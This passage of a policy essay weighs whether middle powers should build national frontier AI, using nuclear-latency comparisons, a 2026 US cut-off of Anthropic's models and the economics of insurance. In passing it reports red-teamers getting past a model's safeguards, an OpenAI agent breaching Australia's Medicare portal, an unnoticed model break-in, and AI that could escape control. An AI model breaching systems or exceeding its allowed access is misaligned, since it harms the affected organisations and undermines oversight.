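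The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began enriching to 20% and then 60% in 2021, probably to push Washington into returning, according to War on the Rocks, but Washington did not return. Zimmt (2025) judges in *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point* that by June 2025 Iran could have brought its enriched uranium to weapons grade in less than two weeks and was probably a few months from a first weapon. The IAEA's last estimate of that stock, 440.9 kilograms at 60%, dates from the day Israel attacked.

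Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war that month. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and also brought strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of the crisis that began in October 2023, concludes that Iran's capability failed to deter major attacks and that, in its evidence, "more nuclear capability correlated with less security". That fairly describes 2023 to 2025, but in 2024 Iran also fought Israel directly, lost much of its air defence, and saw its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, much weakened. Israel might have attacked a weaker nuclear programme too, given the same opportunity.

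The case fits poorly with Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained and racing programmes. American intelligence told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. By that account Iran was showing restraint, at least on the final step, yet it was treated as the theory predicts a racing state would be. Israeli leaders did not believe Iran was holding back, and its stock of 60% uranium had no convincing civilian use. Volpe's theory explains this better, because Iran was so close to a weapon that its promise not to build one had lost most of its value.

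In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still thinks the strategy can work. He names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to use it, because each can make bomb material and few outsiders think any of them has a weapons project. All three are American allies, and none has faced an enemy as determined as Iran's.

Zimmt (2026) reports in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* that the attacks have strengthened calls within Iran to reconsider stopping short of a weapon. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let them see. Without inspectors, Iran has no good way to show that it is holding back, even if it is.

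### Britain's second centre of decision

Britain's case for an independent deterrent concerns weapons it actually has, but supporters of national AI can still borrow the argument, which starts from doubt about American protection. During the Cold War, a Soviet leader might have wondered whether an American president would really risk Chicago to save Hamburg. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes the problem as one where the stakes would be existential for the ally and the attacker but not for the guarantor. When the Ministry of Defence chose the Trident missile in 1980, it argued that Moscow would also have to reckon with a second centre of decision in London.

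Suppose Moscow put the chance of an American nuclear response at 50% and the chance of a separate British one at 30%. The chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. The British threat can therefore be useful without being very credible, and even if Britain trusts the Americans, as long as the Soviet leader doubts them.

In the AI equivalent, a hostile state that wanted to use AI to break into Polish power stations might hope that Washington would withhold its best defensive systems. The attacker would gain less from that if Europe had good systems of its own. This is a reasonable argument for defensive tools, and for keeping some of them under European control.

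For a frontier AI project, the same arithmetic works against safety. A higher chance that somebody will act strengthens nuclear deterrence, where everybody hopes the threat will be enough, but with dangerous AI the aim is for nobody to go ahead. If three developers each have a 90% chance of holding back a system that turns out to be dangerous, and they decide independently, all three hold back 73% of the time. Adding a fourth, equally careful developer lowers that to 66%.

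The British argument supports a second testing institute better than a second builder, because the institute would add a second centre of judgement. If two institutes test a system independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a given fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%.

British independence also has limits. Britain draws its missiles from a stock shared with the United States and relies on American maintenance, though it makes its own warheads and can fire without permission. Similarly, the owner of a national model trained on American chips could run the weights freely but might not be able to replace them. The missiles, however, remain useful for decades, which gives Britain time to react if the Americans withdraw their help.

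Michael Quinlan, the official who did most to shape the 1980 argument, had little faith in latent weapons. Fuhrmann quotes his objection that deterrence with an unbuilt bomb requires world leaders to have a "long-sighted wisdom" that it would be unwise to count on.

### An ability that goes out of date

Nuclear latency lasts because the requirements for a working bomb do not change. The type of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 would destroy a city today, and enriched uranium keeps for millions of years. A country that stops at 20% enrichment has already done nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons-grade. Even strikes on the enrichment plants do not remove all of a country's latency. Citrinowicz points out in *Significant achievements yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* that force cannot erase what Iranian scientists know.

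The AI frontier keeps advancing, by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Suppose a coalition gets within 14 points of the frontier and then stops because it has shown that it could build a frontier model. After two years it would be 42 points behind. If it then resumed and improved twice as fast as the leaders, it would gain 14 points a year on them and need three years to catch up, compared with one year if it had never paused. Its chips would also be ageing while the leaders bought new ones.

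To keep the gap constant, it would also have to improve by 14 points a year. That requires regular training runs, new chips and a full research staff, unless it copies the leaders, in which case its position depends on them. A country can partly keep up by downloading each new open-weight model, but everyone else can too, so this gives no one leverage. In AI, then, a country can't gain influence without continuing to pay most of the cost of a follower model.

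The long delay also weakens the threat. Leicht's plan would take about two years, compared with two weeks for Iran to reach weapons-grade uranium. Fuhrmann argues that delay lets the other side forget about the threat, discount a distant harm, or stop the project, which Washington could do by withholding chips. A president who cuts off an ally's access to American models may have left office before any European rival exists.

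### What others can see

Inspectors can visit centrifuge halls, but a better training method leaves no comparable physical evidence. A computing cluster that serves hospitals today could also train a frontier model next month.

A government can show ability fairly easily by releasing a model and letting others test it, but showing restraint is much harder. Japan can point to decades of inspections that account for its plutonium, while a country with 100,000 advanced chips has no comparable record. Its rivals would have to trust its word that it was not preparing a large training run, and the cases above suggest that rivals who are already nervous will not trust it.

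AI development also has no clear line to stop at. AI models improve by degrees, whereas a state either has a bomb or does not, and a nuclear test publicly shows that it does. A model close behind the frontier already has many of the abilities that make frontier models worrying. A government could set its own limit, for example by promising never to use more than a stated amount of compute on one training run. Others would still need a way to check that it kept the promise, and the limit would need regular revision because better methods produce stronger models from the same compute.

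### When the programme is useful anyway

The ability to build a bomb benefits a state only when others fear it, whereas an AI programme can read medical scans and write software from its first year, which offsets part of its cost. This is AI's one clear advantage in the comparison, but it is smaller than it looks. Enrichment plants also earn money by selling reactor fuel, as the joint German, British and Dutch enrichment company does.

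Useful models also make a promise to stop less credible, because a government that profits from its models has reason to improve them whether or not others meet its demands. This raises r. Meanwhile, t is low because few parliaments would vote $500 billion or more to carry out a threat. Suppose a European coalition has a 15% chance of building if Washington refuses its demands and a 10% chance if Washington agrees. Agreeing then spares Washington only 5% of the harm it expects from a new rival.

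That harm may be small as well. Washington made concessions to Japan and West Germany partly because it badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and a treaty system had the same purpose. There is no such consensus about AI. American companies would dislike losing European customers, but Leicht hopes American officials will ignore a European project until its chips arrive, and they may.

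A safety-minded government also has trouble making its threat believable, because it thinks that carrying it out would make the world more dangerous, as even a careful newcomer does in Armstrong's race model. Others know that a government that accepts this reasoning would rather not follow through. The threat is most believable from a government that worries little about the race, the opposite of what supporters of a careful builder have in mind.

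### How much influence to count on

The threat to build is most believable as a response to being cut off. If Washington permanently withdrew its best models from Europe, European leaders would face high stakes and public anger, and voters might accept sacrifices they would never accept for a safety treaty. In the same terms, t might rise to 50% while r stayed at 10%. This case best fits Fuhrmann's conditions, since he thinks latency works when the stakes are high and the state is content to hold back as long as others leave it alone. To make the threat credible, the coalition would need the chips and engineers before the cut-off, because it could hardly count on buying American chips afterwards.

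Using the threat to win new safety rules is much less promising. The concessions a safety-minded government wants most, such as a limit on the largest training runs, would burden the leading companies heavily, and a doubtful threat two years away gives them little reason to agree. Less burdensome concessions are easier to get, but a government can often get them by other means, as Britain did when it recovered its early access to American models.

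An adviser who has to value bargaining power should therefore ask negotiators what concession they want, who would have to grant it, and what that person or company would lose by doing so. If they want an American company to give testers a few weeks' early access, a frontier project is a far too expensive way to get it. If they want a permanent guarantee of supply, a joint reserve of chips and trained staff might help, especially if several countries own it together, as Germany, Britain and the Netherlands did with their centrifuges. Shared ownership makes a sudden dash for the frontier harder, so a promise not to attempt one is more credible.

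## Insuring against cut-offs and accidents abroad

The last benefit that supporters of building claim is insurance. A shared reserve of chips and trained staff could keep AI running if a foreign supplier stopped, which would help even a government that never used the reserve in bargaining. But three things can go wrong abroad, and each calls for different precautions. A supplier can cut off access, a foreign system can cause damage at home, or a foreign state or company can get so far ahead in AI that it can dictate to everyone else.

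| Option | Access stops | A foreign system causes harm | A foreign actor gains overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and regulate | Several suppliers, stored open-weight models | Duties to report and repair | Little |
| Evaluate | Nothing to switch to | Can find some faults before release | Early warning |
| Research lab | People who can adapt an open model | Better ways to control agents | Defensive tools |
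| Follower model | A fallback for ordinary work | Nothing | Little, because it is behind |
| Frontier project | A full replacement, if it succeeds | Nothing, and a new source of accidents | A counterweight, if it succeeds in time |

### The June cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's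 own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware, as Martin points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same task. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders at other firms took a similar view. They signed an open letter calling Anthropic's models only an incremental advance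 on rivals, including Kimi, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

British testers had also found weaknesses in Fable 5. Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute team that attacks models to find their faults, wrote on launch day that his team had got past some of its safeguards within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Nobody has shown that this contributed to the order.

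Allied governments had no warning. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for a British exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. In Brussels, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against trusted partners. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the order arrived just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, Washington's alliance on chip supply chains. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, 2026). He wanted Canada to build more and to diversify.

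At the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

Others drew different lessons from the same event. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, preferred smaller, more efficient models and asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of racing. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both views. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that British firms including BAE Systems and Babcock announced they would design a "fully sovereign frontier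 AI model".

Access came back in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June Washington let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States (Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. In return for the lifting of the controls, the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity to Washington. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

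The order made no exception for testers in allied governments. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations with both models before release. Every organisation that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June was American, so the institute presumably lost both models. Only American state testers are known to have worked on Fable 5 during the ban, when CAISI examined its old and new safeguards. Parts of America's own National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5, because its red teams had received the technology through Project Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

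The direct damage was probably small. The Next Web reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days. Few users could have come to depend on it that quickly, except those whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk that the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Everyone could go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship the week before. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can cut off its allies within hours, but we can learn very little from it about the harm a long cut-off would do.

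### Models that reached allies late

The June order was the most abrupt of several restrictions in 2026.

| Month | Model | Who got it first | What happened to allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected Glasswing members | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined later; Australia waited two months |
| June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members, then only US organisations after the ban | The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing it in September |
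| June | GPT-5.6 | Partners vetted at Washington's request | Most customers had to wait |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved Glasswing partners | The British institute could not test it before release |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | US government testers | The British institute lost early access until October |

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Project Glasswing. The order ended that plan within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, by which time Anthropic had a newer version that the agency could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

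Washington also asked OpenAI to limit a model release, so it was not merely punishing Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled over military contracts. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become the "long-term default" (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*). By August, however, both companies needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary.

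In all these cases Washington or the company held back the newest models while older ones stayed on sale, so allies faced delays, mostly of a few weeks to three months. A country that gets every American model three months late is still closer to the frontier than one relying on a follower model that trails by four to seven months. A follower is therefore useful as insurance only if the delays grow longer than its lag.

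The risks of being cut off may well grow. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". The French AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), thinks a large or lasting cut-off is unlikely for ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting, but it cites precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has been unable to use American digital services since Washington imposed sanctions in 2025. Both cases were punishments, and an ally at odds with Washington would have more to fear than one that was merely further back in the queue for access.

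### What would keep working

On the evening of 12 June, a country with no model of its own could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and every open-weight model it had downloaded. An adviser can recommend inexpensive ways to improve on that position.

Buying from several companies protects a country well against a bankruptcy, a technical failure or a dispute with one supplier, but poorly against US government orders that cut off all American suppliers together. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of losing any one American supplier in a given year. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing two in the same year would be 1%. But if eight of those ten percentage points come from orders that affect all American companies, the chance of losing both is just over 8%. The second supplier should therefore be outside the United States. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7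 that it should make "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. Gomez has a commercial interest in selling that second model, but his reasoning is sound, provided that customers will accept a weaker model.

The next step is to store open-weight models. The French council warns that American companies could still cut off their services even if the data and machines were in France, because they control them. Downloaded weights avoid that problem. Kimi K2.7 did as well as Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, though its successor Kimi K3 later failed at the harder Chrome tests. The country also needs machines to run the model, engineers to maintain it, and testers to look for hidden faults. At the price Leicht's budget implies, 10,000 chips with their share of a data centre would cost about $1 billion, a five-hundredth of that budget. The government could use the chips for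 research until an emergency. In an emergency they would serve only essential users, so the government should decide in advance who comes first.

A follower model would add little to this while trustworthy open weights are still available. Narayan, the British AI minister, told a House of Commons committee that a country that gives up the frontier in defence accepts very significant compromises in its security. That counts against using a follower model for the most sensitive work. If developers stopped publishing open weights, the stored models would keep working but fall further behind each year. A government could keep a team ready to train a replacement, but the team would need regular practice in a research lab to work as fast as SK Telecom did.

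A finished frontier project would replace American models completely. Until then, it would depend on American agents and chips, which would leave it more exposed to a cut-off than an ordinary customer.

Some cut-offs are good for safety. If Washington withdrew a model because testers had found that it could escape human control, a safety-minded government should want that model off everywhere, and would have to consider shutting down any equally capable model of its own. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who called the June order "cartoonish", speculated that people worried about AI's existential risks might welcome it for slowing development (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Insurance makes sense against arbitrary or hostile cut-offs, and for hospitals and power companies that need some model in order to keep operating. It makes much less sense as a guarantee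 that the most dangerous abilities will always be available.

### When a foreign system does the damage

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

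An Australian model would not have prevented this. OpenAI made the agent, and an Australian model would not have changed the agent's training or its access to the internet. Australian officials could have used AI to find weaknesses in the portal beforehand, but a bought or downloaded model would have been enough for that, as would ordinary care. In its advice after the June ban, the University of Surrey urges governments to keep spending on basic security, which still does a great deal to prevent attacks. A home-built agent could also cause an accident, this time inside the country's own networks.

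The three-month delay is more promising to fix, and a law could do it. The delay includes the time the company takes to notice the breach and the time it then takes to tell the victim, and a duty to report shortens only the second. With a five-day reporting deadline, Australia would have heard on day 15 if OpenAI noticed the breach after ten days, but on day 85, hardly sooner than it did, if OpenAI noticed after 80. Anthropic overlooked one of its own models' break-ins until it gathered records for METR, so slow detection is a real possibility. A useful law would therefore also require developers to keep their agents' records and search them regularly.

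The law must also put the duty to report on the right organisation. Narayan planned to tighten the rules under which British operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher. That will help when the operator knows about the breach. In the Medicare case the victim did not know, and only the developer could have raised the alarm. Anthropic's June agreement does put a duty to report on the developer, but the reports go to Washington. A middle power needs to receive such reports itself, and it can make them a condition of selling AI in its market.

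Testing also helps prevent accidents, since an institute may catch an agent that ignores limits before customers get it. A research lab can work on better ways to contain agents, which would protect other countries as well. A follower or frontier project adds no protection against accidents beyond what these cheaper options offer.

### Bengio's case for defensive labs

The last danger is that someone abroad builds AI powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, or loses control of such a system. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern deep learning, has made the most serious argument for building in response. Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the Journal of Democracy, argues that regulation and treaties can make a dangerous system less likely, but somebody may still ignore them. People alone might not be able to stop a system more capable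 than they are, so defenders would need powerful AI of their own. Whoever held it could abuse it, so Bengio proposes spreading the work among several non-profit labs, independent of companies and armies and jointly overseen by democratic governments.

Unlike most arguments for national AI, this one is about safety. It also addresses the concentration of power, which would be a problem even if the leading systems behaved perfectly. Nolan quotes Bengio as saying he does not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part" of it. Washington's order in June supports the argument in one respect, because it took Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defence.

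The strength of this argument for a frontier project depends on how close to the frontier a defender must be. Defenders against software attacks must be very close, because attackers search the same programs for flaws, and a defender whose tools are five months behind gives them five months to use what they find. Early access to the best American model leaves a much smaller gap than a domestic model that trails the frontier would. Against an engineered epidemic, vaccines, sensors and stockpiles matter at least as much as the defender's model. Nobody knows how strong the defence must be against an AI system that has escaped control.

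An allied lab's usefulness also depends on where the threat comes from. If it came from a terrorist group or a careless company whose system was behind the best, American companies would have reason to help, and an allied lab would be a second line of defence. If the United States or China attacked with a decisive lead, only a lab very near the frontier could do anything, and Leicht's coalition would need at least two years to get that close. Its lab might be ready too late, or might provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

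The defender must also remove more danger than it adds by joining the race. In the earlier example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a careful fourth team raised the chance of disaster from 33% to 36%, so that team's defences would have to stop one disaster in twelve to bring the chance back to 33%. That does not sound impossible, and a supporter of Bengio's plan could fairly say that opponents of building ignore this benefit. But disasters in the model happen when the winner's system fails, and the careful team wins only about one race in ten, so it would usually have to contain a system stronger than its own.

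Bengio's own work suggests a cheaper version. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million, which is a research lab's budget. It wants to build AI that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals, and that could check actions proposed by less trustworthy agents. If such a system works, the leading companies could adopt it, and the world would get much of the protection without another competitor. If it works only when it is as capable as the agents it checks, LawZero will need either its own frontier-scale compute or a leading company willing to provide it, and the case for a public frontier project becomes stronger.

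### What the insurance would have to be worth

A frontier project is worth its cost as insurance alone if its chance of success, multiplied by the expected losses that success would avert, exceeds that cost. If the project costs $500 billion and has a 40% chance of success, which is only an assumption, those losses must exceed $1.25 trillion ($500 billion ÷ 0.4). That is about 5% of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. At the $600 billion cost that Leicht's rule now implies, the losses must exceed $1.5 trillion.

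Those figures make the project look better than it is, because its protection starts late. If the model is ready after two years, the four-year budget buys only two years of cover. To break even, the project must avert $625 billion of expected losses in each of those years, or 2.5% of the coalition's output. If the chance of a complete cut-off in any year is 10%, the cut-off would have to cost a quarter of the coalition's output, more than four times the EU's fall in output in the first year of the pandemic. Even a country that relied heavily on AI would be unlikely to lose that much while it still had older and open models.

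The project's chips and company would still be worth something afterwards. If success left assets worth $400 billion, the threshold would fall from $1.25 trillion to $850 billion. Governments, like households, may also sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid a ruinous one. But the project should get credit only for losses that cheaper measures would not avert. If stored models and several suppliers would prevent half of the damage, the total expected loss would have to be $2.5 trillion, double the original threshold, to justify the project. The $1 billion store of open models, with a 90% chance of working when needed, pays for itself if it would avert a little over $1.1 billion in losses when it works.

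The risk of overwhelming foreign power changes the calculation because the losses could be so large. Suppose a coalition valued its independence at $100 trillion. A successful project would then justify its cost if it lowered the chance of losing that independence by 1.25 percentage points, and no finance ministry could rule out an effect that small. But if the attempt also raised the chance of an equally costly catastrophe by half a point, through faster racing or an accident of its own, it would no longer be worth the cost. The price therefore matters much less than whether the project would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

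## Staying out without losing influence

A government that decides against building a frontier model still needs good AI and some say in how others develop it. It can sign contracts for access, use any chokepoint it controls, set conditions for selling in its market, and press for limits on every developer. These all take staff, money and preparation, so a government needs a plan and a budget for staying out, as it would for building.

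### Contracts for access

Most countries now import AI in three ways: people buy subscriptions, companies pay to send requests to a foreign model, and developers download open weights. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that none of these is reliable enough for something a state depends on. Young companies set the terms and change them often, and a customer can rarely enforce a promise about price, speed or the handling of secret data.

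Leicht therefore proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with the main developers. Under these agreements, a government would buy directly for its own ministries and armed forces and set guarantees that apply whenever a domestic firm buys from the same developer. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are early versions, but most are too limited to supply a whole economy. The closest model so far, the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled.

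The guarantees an agreement must include depend on the risk. Leicht describes three risks: a supplier may overcharge, ration supply, or stop it completely. This table lists clauses that would address each one.

| Risk | What the deal should guarantee | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or a weaker product | Capped price rises, and software that also works with rival models | Courts, and competing suppliers |
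| Rationed supply | A minimum daily volume, a maximum response time, and a delivery date for each new model | Courts, if the buyer keeps its own measurements |
| A complete cut-off | Notice, exemptions for hospitals and allied testers, and a copy on secure domestic machines | Mostly the exporting government itself |

Rationing is the easiest of the three to miss. A company short of chips can give its computing power to a training run or to customers at home, and tell a foreign government that it has none to spare. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that customers already get different speeds and allowances, so a country could lose much of its supply without an announced cut-off. Supply figures that the buyer can check itself are the best protection, and spare capacity also helps. Suppose a country's hospitals need 100 million requests a day and the government has contracts with two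 suppliers for 80 million each. If either supplier delivered only a quarter of what it promised, the hospitals would still get everything they need, but the government would normally be paying for 60 million unused requests a day.

A court can make a company pay for missing its service levels, but commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier whose own government forbids delivery, which is the most serious risk. Only a promise between governments covers that case, and no court can hold Washington to it. Leicht relies on American self-interest, since a cut-off would damage the country's credibility and its AI companies' business for a long time. That is a good reason to expect no permanent ban on allies, but it did not prevent a short one in June.

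Washington can also hand out access as a favour. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. A country that receives access this way should expect Washington to ask for something in return.

Leicht would let European allies share a developer such as Mistral as a fallback, on strict terms. Ministers who have paid for a national model tend to answer every warning by saying the project is dealing with it, and they may push hospitals and firms to use a weaker product so that the project has customers. Such a failure can take years to become obvious. The government should therefore decide in advance how far the fallback may lag before funding stops, and leave everyone free to buy something better.

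### The machines that print chips

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint, because its government decides where ASML may export the machines that print advanced chips. It has never let the most advanced machines go to China. In principle, it could warn Washington that American chip supplies will suffer if Europe loses access to American models.

The threat would work slowly, because chipmakers would keep the machines they already have. If the world's stock of AI compute were on course to double every nine months, and chipmakers could only maintain their present rate of output without new machines, the world would have about 24% less compute than otherwise after one year and about 55% less after two. Chipmakers would reduce these losses by improving their designs and moving production from phone chips to AI chips. Refusing spare parts and repairs would have a faster effect, but it would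 also hurt car makers, phone companies and Europe's own chip supply.

For a safety-minded government, this threat is more credible in one respect than threatening to build a rival model. Carrying it out would slow the growth of compute without adding another racer, so others have less reason to think safety concerns would stop the government from following through. They would instead doubt whether it could withstand the response.

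Brookings expects Washington to react even to a carefully presented joint effort by middle powers. It could attach conditions to licences for AI chips, tighten the rules on how customers use American cloud services, or use its military alliances to discourage countries from taking part. It could also invoke Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, against chips and chipmaking equipment. Some American export rules already cover equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington might pressure ASML directly.

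*Against Comparative Advantage* divides the possible American responses into vertical escalation, where the United States answers more harshly in the same field, for example by stopping AI chips as well as models, and horizontal escalation, where it moves the dispute to other fields such as tariffs or defence. A chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the country can endure both, and few could. The Netherlands relies on American forces through NATO, and its government would have to explain to voters why it was risking that protection for access to AI software.

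Countries that act together would be harder for Washington to punish than one acting alone, and Japan and South Korea would be useful partners because they supply chipmaking materials and memory, respectively. But Washington may try to stop such a group from forming. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American alliance on chip supply chains. According to Brookings, recipients could not, under the draft, combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese cooperation body with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers. Whether officials sent the letter is not publicly known.

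Brookings recommends that middle powers make this mutual dependence visible but not use it as pressure, because an open threat would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. That seems right for ordinary disputes. A quiet understanding that a permanent cut-off would affect chip supply may still deter a cut-off, since both sides would face very large losses. It is far less likely to win new safety rules, because Washington would see the demand as blackmail.

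A more aggressive strategy would be to threaten to sell China chipmaking machines if Washington withholds its models. For a safety-minded government, this would work against its own goal. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so the sales would narrow the gap between the two leading countries, and race models predict that developers take the least care when that gap is small.

### Conditions on sale, and using AI well

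A government with a large market can make safety a condition of selling there. Access to Europe has already changed how large American technology companies behave, as Brookings acknowledges despite its complaints about Europe's reliance on regulation. The size of the market limits what a government can demand. If a developer earns a fifth of its profits in the EU, it will comply with a rule that costs less than that and consider leaving over one that costs more. Reporting accidents and keeping records would cost a developer little, but having to delay training everywhere by three months could make it lose its place at the frontier, which is worth more than any single market.

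So market rules can secure reports, tests and notice, but they probably can't slow the race by themselves. They can also leave a country's users worse off, because a company may release its products there late or not at all. Apple and Meta both held AI products back from the EU in 2024, citing its rules.

Britain, which has a smaller market, wants common standards before it passes its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek those standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Yet Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that British officials have also threatened developers with legislation if they are not open about new models. That threat is weaker when companies know that the law must wait for G20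 agreement.

Public purchasing is quicker, and a government needs no foreign consent to use it. Brookings puts purchases by EU public authorities at about €2 trillion a year. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's gigafactories. Buyers could insist that suppliers keep records of what their AI agents do, allow independent testing, and build systems that let customers switch models. In June the European Commission proposed a law that would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchasing decisions. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, with exceptions for security.

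The case for deployment is that a middle power gains more from using AI widely than from training it. Wired-Gov argues that for most work, from shipbuilding to health care, a model close to the frontier is enough if people use it. Suppose the newest model saves a worker ten hours a month and an older one saves nine. A country where 60% of workers use the older model saves an average of 5.4 hours per worker a month, while one where 20% use the newest saves only two. Leicht objects that a small difference in AI can be decisive in some markets, as it can in defence. But a country can import the best models for those uses and spread cheaper ones everywhere else.

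Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and railways, where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. Competing on price would fail, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But Japanese and European manufacturers have decades of factory data and can train shared models without moving the raw data out of their plants, which would give middle powers something others want to buy.

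Deployment also makes a country more dependent. Once foreign AI runs factories as well as offices, replacing it means retraining workers and rebuilding systems. A government that promotes AI without insisting that customers can switch models therefore strengthens its suppliers' position in every later negotiation, including those about safety.

### Agreements among governments

Middle powers have recently tried to bring everyone into a common agreement. In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page call for human control of advanced AI. Støre told The Wall Street Journal that Canada's Mark Carney replied to the invitation within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). The call proposed mandatory testing and perhaps an international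 oversight body, and it soon had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", Hits Radio reported.

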